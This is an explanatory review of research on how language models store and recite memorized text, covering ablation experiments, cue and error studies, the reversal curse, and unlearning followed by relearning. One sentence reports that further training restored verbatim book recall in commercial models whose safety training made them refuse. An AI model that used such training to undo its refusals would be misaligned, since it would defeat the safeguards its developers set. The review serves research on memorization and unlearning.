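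Eichin and colleagues also stopped recall by setting individual weights to zero. They chose the weights whose changes during simulated training on the 64 passages had reduced the loss most. Zeroing 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) was enough, and raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1.

That is about 16,000 weights. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 58,000 bits, while 64 continuations of 32 tokens need only about 6,000 at 3 bits per token. The weights would have room for all the passages, but this doesn't show that they hold them. Eichin and colleagues used the same 64 passages to choose the weights and to test the effect of removing them, so it is also unclear whether the model could still recite other passages without them.

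### What a failed recital shows

Removing a component can stop a recital even if the text was not stored there. A recital ends if the model fails to recognize the passage, loses its place in it, fails to retrieve or work out the next word, or gives a different word a higher probability.

Huang and colleagues found that a model could memorize new passages while its attention heads were frozen. Those heads can't have stored any of the new text, because their weights never changed. But the model would surely have stopped reciting the passages if those heads had been removed, since attention is its only way of moving information from one word to the next.

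Exact-match tests exaggerate such failures. If an edit made the model choose the wrong token at one step in fifteen, at random, the model would still get 93% of the steps right but recite only about 3.6% of 48-token passages in full. That is close to the 3.4% that Merullo and colleagues measured. Measures of overlap with the original can also exaggerate the damage, because after a wrong token the model continues from its mistake and often departs from the passage.

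One of their examples shows that the edit may have removed little of the memorized text. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," the edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". Every word except "London" is from the novel, but an exact-match test would count this as a failure to recall the passage.

Code length gives a better idea of how much of a passage remains after an ablation. For the page of a novel discussed earlier, 50 tokens took 150 bits to encode with a control model and 2.5 bits with the trained one. If they took 20 bits after an ablation, the model would have about a one in a million chance of producing the passage exactly, so an extraction test would find nothing. But the model would still have 130 of the 147.5 bits that training on the passage supplied, or 88%.

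A component may also matter even if removing it has no effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal states. Researchers often delete the direction a probe has found and check whether the model can still do its task. In every case Jiang tested, a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the first, so the information had survived elsewhere in the same layer. Deleting the information more thoroughly showed that most of the model's task performance depended on states that had seemed irrelevant. The study did not examine verbatim recall, but the information needed to recite a passage could survive an ablation in the same way.

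### Experiments that would tell the roles apart

An ablation study needs a suitable comparison. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) shows that ablations can mislead even in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. One common way of switching off a head zeroes part of the layer's output after the layer has mixed the heads together. The five most important heads according to this method included none of the five identified by the correct method.

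Huang then used the correct method to find the five heads that mattered most when the model copied a word from earlier in the text. Four of them were in the first two layers. On examples not used to choose them, removing one of these heads reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. However, removing the five also harmed arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the experiment their effect was no more specific to copying than that of random heads. The first-layer head in Pythia may likewise be important for much more than recall.

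The same precautions would improve studies of recall. Researchers could choose components using one set of passages and test them on another, then compare the effect of removing them with that of removing similar components chosen at random. They could also include text that the model predicts with equal confidence but has not memorized, such as counting sequences. If removing a component harms recall and counting equally, the component probably contributes to confident prediction in general.

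To find out what a component does for recall, an experimenter can disable it, then give the model the correct text before each token and measure the probability it assigns to that token. This keeps an early mistake from affecting the rest of the passage. If the component only starts recall, the probabilities should recover within a few words. If it stores the text, they should stay close to those of a control model that never trained on the passage.

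| Test | Component starts recall | Component carries signals that all text needs | Component holds the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct text at every step after removal | Only the first few tokens become less likely | Tokens become less likely throughout | Tokens fall to the control model's level |
| Test other memorized passages after removal | Their recall also fails to start | Their recall also suffers | They are mostly unaffected |
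| Test ordinary text after removal | Little effect | Clear harm | Little effect |
| Move the component's weights into a control model | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | The passage becomes much more likely |

The table describes components that each do one job, but a real component may do several. If a passage is spread over many layers, each layer would show only a small effect, so researchers would have to remove or transplant components in groups.

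The last test requires moving weights between models. Huang and colleagues moved internal states, which also carried over the results of whatever earlier layers had computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important in such an experiment because it gathers or amplifies signals from elsewhere. They copied weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, one component at a time, while keeping the input the same. Weights in the lower layers appeared to be the source of the new ability, while heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on the signal, and later components turned it into output.

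Sun and colleagues did not study recall, but their method would suit a pair of models that differ only in whether they trained on a passage. It would also help to calibrate the method on text whose location in the network is known, such as the text Chang and colleagues planted or the text memorized by models trained to confine it to removable neurons. If the method can't find that text, it is unlikely to find memorized text in an ordinary model.

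## Which cues start recall and what errors it makes

Psychologists can't switch off parts of a person's brain during recitation, so they study verbatim recall by varying the cue and examining the errors. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, but seldom to determine whether the text is stored or reconstructed.

### Starting in mid-text

Many people can recall the middle of a song only after singing the part before it. In *Entry points into the memory stream* (2023), the blogger William Benzon tested whether ChatGPT has the same limitation. ChatGPT had already produced Hamlet's whole soliloquy from the words "To be or not to be". Benzon then gave it 12 short phrases from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. It recognized all four phrases that opened a sentence, but placed two of them in the wrong part of the speech. It also recognized three of the four phrases that came from inside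 a sentence without cutting across grammatical units, though for two of them it quoted a passage from the end of the speech that did not contain the phrase. It recognized none of the last four, which did cut across grammatical units, as in "fought here have thus". When Benzon hinted that three of these came from a very well-known speech, ChatGPT identified the Gettysburg Address.

If the speech were stored as a chain of single words, "fought here have thus" should be a good cue for recalling it, because the phrase hardly occurs anywhere else. The failure fits reconstruction better, but it also fits a chain whose links are whole phrases, like Rubin's. Twelve prompts to one early chatbot can't show which explanation is right, and recognizing a phrase is a different task from continuing it.

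Larger tests show that models can start reciting a much-copied book from almost any point. Many of the prefixes that Cooper and colleagues took from *Harry Potter* began in the middle of a phrase or even a word, and Llama 3.1 70B could still continue most of them. However, each prefix was 50 tokens long, which is enough to reveal the scene, the speakers and the style, so these cues are as ambiguous as the two lines of Milton that Seamon and colleagues read to Basinger.

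A very short cue gives a model much less to rebuild from. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026) argues that what matters is how many tokens of the prefix a model must combine to identify the right continuation. In artificial sequences, this number predicted how quickly models memorized them. In natural language, adding a unique identifier to the prefix made no detectable difference, probably because ordinary prose contains plenty of cues. Morris and colleagues' model repeated a whole Japanese sequence from a single token. This favours storage, because one token gives almost no information about topic or form, so the weights must have supplied nearly everything that followed.

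Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when a prefix began further into an excerpt, which neither account of human memory predicts. If each part of a text cues the next, recall should work from any point, and their 500-token prefixes were surely long enough to restore the topic and style. Position in the model's input seems to act as a separate cue. Hiding the marker that opens each document from a one-billion-weight model made almost no difference to recall from the start of an excerpt, so the marker does not explain the drop.

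In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text that varied from copy to copy. After training on 128 copies, their eight-billion-parameter model could not recite the unchanged remainder. The longest run it got right covered about 1% of a 500-token continuation on average, compared with 95% for unaltered excerpts. But its perplexity on the remainder was 3.6, compared with about 16 for unaltered excerpts that appeared only once in training. This is a drop from about 4 bits per token to less than 2, so the weights probably held around half of the information needed to recite the text, even though the model failed to recite it.

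The closest match to the running start comes from an older model, GPT-2 Large. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it on short Wikipedia passages with numbered sentences, then asked it for one sentence from a named passage. It gave the right sentence 34.5% of the time, and most of its successes were first sentences. When it recited the whole passage first, it succeeded 98.5% of the time. Training on the sentences in random order also raised the score, to 97%, but duplicating the passages did not help.

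A chain explains these results well. When the sentences were in a fixed order, the model learned to produce the third sentence only after the second, while shuffling put different sentences before each one. Proponents of reconstruction can reply that earlier sentences supply context for later ones. Repeating the test with random strings, which have no meaning to build up, would be one way to decide between the two explanations. Zhu and colleagues showed that the model could recite random strings from beginning to end, with 95% exactly right, but they tested recall of single sentences only on real text.

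### What comes before a line

Capable models often fail when a user asks which line of the American anthem precedes "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) uses this example to illustrate the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Researchers first described the reversal curse in 2023.

Left-to-right training makes the failure unsurprising. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" directly raises the probability of B after A, but not that of A after B. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, set out what working backwards would involve. The model would have to find the earlier line s that maximizes

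P(later line | s) × P(s)

The model can calculate this product for any one candidate, but it can't go through every possible line. A phrase that recurs in the text can let it recall the line without that search. Nwadike and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264 and then 79, it correctly produced 155, because 79 also appears at the start of the sequence, just before 155. "Star-spangled banner" recurs in the anthem and could work in the same way.

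The reversal curse counts against storage that works like a text file, because a person can search a text file in either direction. It also counts against rebuilding from meaning, since someone who knew the anthem's story and rhymes could use a later line as a clue to the one before. It is consistent with a one-way chain, in which each piece of text cues the next. But a model that rebuilds text token by token has also learned its cues from left to right, so the test is better evidence about the direction of recall than about how much the weights hold.

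Later experiments confirm that the order of the training text is the main cause of the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used an artificial set of facts to separate word order from meaning. The models handled inverse relations without difficulty, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a change to the training data can also fix the problem in ordinary left-to-right models.

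In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", and tested whether the models could name the director when given the film. After ordinary training, the models scored near zero. When training also hid words and made the model restore them, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 45%. The score fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the director's name.

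Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. The two directions looked like separate entries, which favours storage, since a single fact that the model could use in both directions should produce closely related states. However, a classifier of this kind can miss complicated relationships, and naming a director is a different task from reciting a passage.

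### Filling gaps and writing in any order

Some developers train models to fill gaps in text by moving a middle section of a document to the end, so that the model has the text on both sides as input when it predicts that section. If models recalled text by reconstructing it from all available constraints, the text after a gap should help about as much as the text before it.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* tested two models with three billion parameters each, one trained on text in the ordinary order and one trained to fill gaps. The gap-filling model had to supply 32 missing tokens, with 100 tokens of context divided between the two sides. It predicted them better when more of the context came before the gap, with perplexity falling from 60 when all of it came after to 28 when all of it came before. For the most repeated excerpts, replacing the preceding text with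 an unrelated passage nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the following text reduced it much less.

This again favours a chain, but part of the difference is unrelated to memory. The model still writes the missing section from left to right, and any text is hard to begin without a lead-in. The perplexities also include excerpts with only a few copies, and the model had not memorized most of these. Training on gaps reduced exact recall from ordinary prefixes, perhaps because each copy of an excerpt had its gap in a different place. The gap-filling model could reproduce 2,230 of roughly 337,000 test passages, compared with 3,279 for the model trained in the usual order.

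Diffusion language models start with some or all tokens hidden and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) hid 20 to 30 tokens at random places in 100-token passages of training text. A model with 1.1 billion weights could restore some of these passages exactly from the remaining tokens.

Filling in missing words is much easier than continuing a text, and students could do it even in ballads they didn't know. To check whether a model was only guessing, Luo and colleagues hid a quarter of the tokens in emails from its training text and in emails from another collection. The model assigned a higher probability to the missing tokens in the training emails. This is evidence of memory, although those emails may also be easier to guess.

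They then prompted the diffusion model and a left-to-right model with the text that came before each of 3,000 email addresses. The two models were the same size and were trained on the same data. They counted the addresses that each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 tries.

| Model | All tokens filled in at once | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion weights | not applicable | 213 |
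| Diffusion, 1.1 billion weights | 0 | 16 |
| LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights | 9 | 179 |

Filling in all of an address's tokens at once works far worse than filling them in one at a time, so each recovered token seems to act as a cue for the others. If the weights supplied each address as a finished unit, the two methods should work nearly equally well. Both a chain and a reconstruction would produce this result. Filling in every token at once could also mix up two memorized addresses, because the model chooses each token without using the others.

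Models such as LLaDA seem less tied to one direction. According to Luo and colleagues, LLaDA has outperformed GPT-4o on a test of completing text in reverse. Ordinary models therefore probably recall text in only one direction because of how developers train them, and a neural network's weights could hold text in a form that allows recall in either direction.

### What the errors look like

In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues also accepted 50-token continuations that differ from the original by up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements. The table gives the percentage of test passages each method finds.

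| Model and text | Exact under greedy decoding | At least a 0.1% chance of an exact match | At least a 0.1% chance with up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.2% | 20.3% | 32.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Pythia 12B, emails | 3.8% | 6.1% | 7.8% |

Even the more generous exact test misses 37% of the recall in *The Great Gatsby*, 45% in Wikipedia and 22% in the emails. The looser standard found no recall in a book published after the models' training, so its extra matches are not simply lucky guesses. But the passages from *The Great Gatsby* overlap, with a new one starting every 20 characters, so a single unusual dash can make about ten of them fail. There must therefore be far fewer separate errors than failed passages.

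Most of the differences Cooper and colleagues show are tiny. Llama 2 70B writes "honeycomb" for "honey-comb" and leaves out a space beside a dash. Where the Books3 copy of *The Great Gatsby* has the misprint "whe Daisy", the model writes "when Daisy". This resembles the correction made by the student who restored "mighty rough road" after hearing a version with "tough". But the model probably also trained on copies without the misprint, so it may be repeating their wording.

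OLMo 2 13B changes a content word in a standard paragraph about the Academy Awards, replacing "Executive Committee" with "Award Committee". The substitution keeps the grammar and roughly the same meaning, as we would expect if the model were reconstructing the text. But the paragraph appears on the pages for many different years, and an older version may have used the model's wording, so the model may instead have recalled stored text.

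Cooper and colleagues say the differences are in spelling, punctuation and minor points of syntax, and suggest they may come from different editions or from the model's general knowledge of English. They don't count omissions and substitutions separately. Nobody seems to have sorted a large sample of such errors by whether they preserve the meaning and form of the original.

When recall fails completely, the output can become repetitive. In Xu and colleagues' eight-billion-weight model, only about 25% of the tokens in a continuation were distinct when the excerpt appeared once in the training data, compared with 54% in the books themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that failed retrieval causes the repetition. But when they replaced the excerpts' openings, the model also failed to recite them, yet 47% of its tokens were distinct, which counts against this explanation.

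### How to classify the errors

Substitutions that keep the sense and grammar would be weaker evidence for reconstruction in a model than in a person. If the weights store a passage word for word except for one gap, the model must still output something there, and its general language ability will usually supply a word that fits. An experiment would have to distinguish filling such a gap from reconstruction throughout the passage.

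1. Insert new passages into a model's training text, each in a single wording so that other editions can't explain the errors. Include rhymed verse, and train a control model without them.
2. Give the model prefixes from all parts of each passage and record the first place where its greedy output departs from the original. Later errors may be consequences of the first.
3. Classify each departure as skipped text, a jump to another passage or a substitution. For substitutions, note whether the new word keeps the meaning, grammar, rhyme and metre.
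4. Run the control model on the same preceding text and compare its preferred word with the error.

If most errors are skips and jumps, the model probably follows a stored sequence but sometimes continues from the wrong place. If most are words the control model would predict, general ability is filling in where specific information is missing. This would fit stored corrections to ordinary predictions, but a stored chain with gaps would produce the same errors. Substitutions that keep a rhyme or metre would be more informative if the control model's predictions don't keep it. They would suggest that training on the passage strengthened the constraints of rhyme or metre without determining the exact word.

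In a second version, the experimenters could alter a ballad as Wallace and Rubin did, by replacing some rhyming words with words that don't rhyme. Every training copy would use the altered text. A model that stores the sequence should learn the changed words after enough copies and rarely restore the originals. A model that relies on the form should have more trouble with the changed words, and its errors should tend to restore the rhyme. The control model is needed here too, because a restored rhyme may simply be the more likely word.

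### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A language model can't leave gaps in a recital the way Rubin's students did. An experimenter could partly correct for this by counting a step as a blank when no token has a probability above, say, 50%, and counting only confident mistakes as altered words. Otherwise the model's guesses will make it seem to reconstruct more than a person who knows equally little.

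People also tire, lose concentration and improve with practice, and each recital can change what they remember. A trained model's weights stay the same while it generates text, so an experimenter learns little from repeating a test under greedy decoding. Sampling produces variation, but most of it comes from the random choice of tokens, so it isn't comparable to the differences between two performances by one of Wallace and Rubin's singers.

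Models forget when they are trained further, not as time passes. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023), a six-billion-parameter model learned new sentences in three exposures and then trained on news stories. Its recall fell steeply over the first ten updates and slowly after that, and it could still recall some sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. Orhan compares this curve with the one for human memory of things learned decades ago. The shapes are similar, but many processes produce a fast drop followed by a slow one.

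Models can recognize exact wording better than people can. After training once on 600 sentences, most of Orhan's models could tell almost every one of them from a new sentence, well above his estimate for people. They remained very accurate when the alternative was a paraphrase or differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". People tend to remember the gist and lose such details. Orhan chose training settings that maximized memory, so a single exposure in ordinary training would produce a weaker memory.

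Training explains some of this difference. A person who retells a story usually succeeds if the listener understands it, but a model's training rewards only the probability of the exact next token, with no credit for a synonym. Exact wording is therefore less surprising from a model than from one of Bartlett's readers. Ordinary training also supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so the model is never trained to continue a passage from its own output. This may be why a single wrong word can make it stop reproducing the passage.

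## What unlearning removes

Unlike changing the cue, unlearning alters a model's weights so that the model loses some of what it learned. If a passage is stored separately, unlearning should remove it completely without harming the model's general abilities, but if the model reconstructs the passage, unlearning should either damage those abilities or leave the passage recoverable.

A failed deletion is limited evidence for reconstruction, because a crude method can miss a passage that has its own place in the weights, or damage whatever is stored next to it. A passage can also stay in a model's weights after it disappears from the output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, therefore separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only aim to stop the model from producing it.

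Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer, the procedure has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

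where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. At zero, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year the training text gave. For a passage, the same would have to hold for all the wording that general knowledge leaves open. The difference in code length, S, can't confirm this. It depends on the probabilities that the model outputs, and unlearning can change those while the information survives deeper in the network.

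### How developers make a model forget

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Each update moves the weights in the direction that makes the passage less probable. Because this soon harms the model's other abilities, developers usually add ordinary training on text that the model should keep:

loss to minimize = −(loss on the passage) + λ × (loss on text to keep)

where λ sets the balance. A gentler relative, negative preference optimization, penalizes the model for agreeing with the text it should forget. Neither needs to change much to stop a recital. Cutting one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 makes an exact recital 99 times less likely but adds less than 7 bits to the code length, a small part of the 147.5 that training supplied for the novel page.

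Sparse fine-tuning also trains the model against the passage, but changes only the weights that affect the passage most, such as the 0.1% that Stoehr and colleagues selected. The method relies on those weights having little effect on anything else.

To prune a model, the developer scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the memorized text, then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero, with no further training. One scoring method, integrated gradients, adds up a neuron's effect on the output as its activity rises from zero to its normal level.

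The surest way to remove a passage is to train a new model, called a control model, without it. This takes as much compute as the original training and requires finding every copy of the passage. Distillation avoids that search. It starts with a teacher, a model that has already undergone unlearning, and trains a new network, the student, to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token. Because the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what is in the teacher's outputs.

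### Prompts that the unlearning did not cover

In 2024 Huang and colleagues tested whether three of these methods had removed passages from the smallest GPT-Neo or only blocked recall from the prompt used for unlearning. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the model had memorized. They made about a thousand altered prompts per passage. Some extended up to 20 tokens into the continuation or began partway through the original prompt, and others had one word replaced with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens the model reproduced correctly before its first mistake, counting only the most successful altered prompt for each passage.

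| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompt | Prompt with a similar word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, altered prompts raised the share of passages the model recited in full from 22% to 56%. Pruning was more resistant to these prompts, but the pruned model often repeated itself in response.

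Huang and colleagues take these results as further evidence that recall is tied to general ability. But a stored chain with a blocked start would behave in much the same way, because a prompt that runs a few tokens into the continuation carries the model past the block. The unlearning methods were also weak, leaving more than a fifth of the passages fully recitable from the same prompt used to train against them, so the result may reflect the methods more than where the text was.

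In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on short, simple stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, the 100 repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They then tried to remove the memorized text by pruning and by integrated gradients. Both methods did more damage to the model when the memorized text was an ordinary story. Integrated gradients removed the random strings almost cleanly but left the stories largely intact.

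The third view predicts this, since a random string needs its own place in the weights, whereas a memorized story can share components with other stories. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training favors the shared solution even when a separate one is available. However, they measured damage only on other stories. Removing a random string might have harmed the model's memory of other random strings, in which case the string would be separate from the model's storytelling ability but not from everything else.

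### Relearning

Exact recall is easy to suppress. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), negative preference optimization reduced exact matches from nearly 100% to none. Much of the research since 2025 is about whether a little further training brings such text back, and it usually does.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six methods to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to make it forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. At the mildest setting, gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on this text from 78.9% to 65.4%, but accuracy on text it was meant to keep fell almost as much, from 65.5% to 54.0%. Negative preference optimization did little harm, but accuracy on the text to be forgotten was still 76.2%. After one pass of further training on that text, accuracy returned to between 75% and 79%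 for all the methods.

When developers make many deletion requests in a row, some settings damage a model so badly that further training can't repair it. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that forgetting was usually either reversible or badly damaging to the model. They report one case where it seemed both lasting and confined to its target, a combination they consider exceptionally hard to achieve. We would expect this pattern if models reconstruct text, but also if they store passages that overlap in the weights.

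Training on the forgotten text could simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out. They unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Their recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and it came to at least 88% for facts from the model's main training. The ratio flatters the recovery, because the test was multiple choice. With four options, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, and if the original scored 70%, its recovery rate would be 36%. Even so, 88% is far above that, so most of the facts had survived. Facts that the model had learned in a short extra round of training were harder to recover. Tests that insert material this way and then remove it may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

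Unlearned passages can also return after further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The model recited the excerpt again after further training on general descriptions of the characters. Those descriptions did not contain the excerpt's wording, so the wording must have come from the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training also restored verbatim recall of books in commercial models that refuse to recite them when asked, although those refusals came from safety training rather than unlearning.

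Yoon and colleagues asked what the new training text must have in common with the old. They unlearned facts about invented authors, including questions that asked for an author's full name. Further training on the same form of question about other authors restored more of the names than training on different questions about the forgotten authors, even though only the latter contained the names. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a way of answering one form of question and left the names in place. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them, the names were less likely to return.

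### How text can be hidden without being erased

Ordinary further training can hide what a model knows in the same way. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked facts that a model learned one after another. Some facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any question had kept about 69% of the log-probability they gained when it learned them. When the model failed, it usually answered with the newest fact. Part of the 69% may come from the general form of the statements, which later facts would have reinforced.

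In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers resembled only those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined for good.

Their explanation is that the internal states for all the facts have a component in common. If α is the share of that component, each update moves the state for every old fact by roughly

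−α × (average error on the new facts)

All the old facts therefore shift together towards the new answers. The differences between them survive, but the model can't read them out. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift raises the loss because of a step that rescales the model's internal states, so training reverses it. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up, and these erase the fact.

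Palit and colleagues studied facts and did not test unlearning. But gradient ascent on a batch of passages also pushes many texts in a common direction, so it could hide them all by a similar shift and leave most of the information about each one intact.

### Savings

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people can't recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885. If a list first takes time L to learn and later takes time Lₜ to relearn, the savings are

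Q = (L − Lₜ) ÷ L

*Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves that savings, Q, equals the fraction of the original memory that remains, however well the person first learned the list. The proof assumes that memory grows steadily with study time, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well. A language model's loss does not fall steadily, so if savings are 50% after one unlearning method and 30% after another, we can't tell which method removed more.

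In *Memory*, Ebbinghaus describes learning lists of 16 nonsense syllables, six lists at a time. A day later he could relearn them in about two thirds of the original time, saving about 420 seconds. To find out what he had retained, he also relearned the syllables in altered orders.

| Order on the second day | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 420 seconds |
| Skipping 1 syllable at a time | 152 seconds |
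| Skipping 2 | 94 seconds |
| Skipping 3 | 78 seconds |
| Skipping 7 | 42 seconds |
| Shuffled | 12 seconds |

Ebbinghaus saved almost no time when he learned familiar syllables in a random order, so the memory that remained was of their sequence. He did save time when he skipped a syllable, which he would not have done if each syllable were linked only to the next.

Ebbinghaus also learned stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan*. He needed fewer than half as many repetitions for them as for even his shortest lists of syllables. Relearning them the next day took about half the original effort, about the same proportion as for lists of 24 syllables. Rhyme, metre and meaning made the stanzas easier to learn on both days, so the savings on the second day came from something he had acquired on the first.

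The longest recorded interval between learning and testing may be that of the psychologist Richard Atkinson. For his doctoral research in 1954, he learned lists of adjectives so well that he could score 84 participants as they called out the words. Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues tested him 67 years later (*Two case studies of very long-term retention*, 2021). He learned two new lists of 12 and 14 of these adjectives, half in the original order and half scrambled. As each word appeared, he had to say the next. Over 15 rounds, he got an average of 2.9 words right in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He did not realize that the words came from his dissertation.

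Maxcey and colleagues, who include Atkinson himself, call the result anecdotal and report no statistics, since one man could have produced it by chance in two sessions. But both halves used the same kind of words from the same source, so his vocabulary and his practice with such lists can't explain a difference between them.

### Which control would tell

Fast relearning in a language model has at least three possible causes. The wording may have survived unlearning. The model may have lost the wording but kept constraints that narrow it down, such as the plot, the names and the metre. Or the model may be good at learning English text in general. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have measured savings against different baselines, including the learner's own first attempt, alternative associations and models that never had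 the training. These baselines rule out different explanations for the savings.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the control until the two gave almost the same outputs, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. They got the same result when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

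So a model can behave like a control and still differ from it internally. This is a problem for tests that measure only outputs, such as the MUSE benchmark's measure of verbatim memorization. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes this measure as the overlap between a model's continuation and the original. But Korean is a skill, so the imitating model may have kept a general grasp of the language without keeping any particular sentence.

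For a passage, the control model should therefore learn both the original and a version that replaces many words with others that fit the meaning, grammar and metre equally well. The replacements serve the same purpose for wording as Atkinson's scrambled lists did for order. The table uses invented numbers of updates to show how the results might look.

| Model | Updates to learn the original | Updates to learn the altered version |
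|---|---|---|
| Control, never trained on the passage | 12 | 13 |
| Unlearned, only constraints survive | 7 | 8 |
| Unlearned, wording survives | 4 | 10 |

Comparing how quickly each model learns the original and an altered version distinguishes the two unlearned models. The model that kept the wording needs six fewer updates for the original than for the altered version, while the model that kept only constraints and the control each need one fewer. Comparing the unlearned models with the control on the original alone would not distinguish them, because both relearn it faster than the control learns it. The altered version must be new to all the models, which is hard to ensure for a famous text with many editions.

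Even this experiment would not distinguish a stored sequence from stored corrections to ordinary predictions, because both contain the wording. Researchers could look for the layers that hold the trace by adapting a method from a study of speech models that had switched from one language to another. *Lost but not erased* (2026) swaps blocks of layers between such a model and a counterpart and measures which combinations relearn the first language faster.

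### Making text removable

If ordinary training mixes memorized text with general ability, a developer might instead reserve some neurons for memorization from the start. Ghosal and colleagues tried this in the MLP layers, training only the reserved neurons on repeated stories and only the remaining neurons on all other text. The model learned less well than one trained normally. Removing the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

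The experimenters knew which neurons the repeated text had changed, but deletion still did damage. Damage after deletion therefore can't prove that a model was rebuilding the text from shared abilities.

Memorization sinks, their second design, keep 70% of the MLP neurons active for all text and set aside the other 30% as sinks. Each training document has an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of about a third of the sinks, and copies of a document share the same selection. Updates from other documents disturb memorized wording in the shared neurons but seldom reach that particular selection, so the wording builds up in the sinks. The shared neurons learn the general patterns that occur in all documents. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

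On the small collection of stories, deleting the sinks left the model about as good as a normally trained one on new stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. If the same percentage held for the page of a novel that takes a control model 150 bits, the page would take 99 bits after deletion, and the model could not recite it. But about 51 of the 147.5 passage-specific bits, over a third, would still be in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorized and new text.

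The design depends on recognizing copies of a document so that they get the same identifier. It worked when 10% of the repeated documents had the wrong identifier, but much less well when 50% did. Near-copies would also need the original's identifier, and Shilov and colleagues found many of them even after duplicate removal. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined user could still extract the text.

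Their success shows that training can make memorized prose largely separable from the ability to write prose. Their results with repeated stories suggest that ordinary models don't keep the two apart. Still, the success counts against a strong reconstruction view, which holds that recitation must be entangled with general ability.

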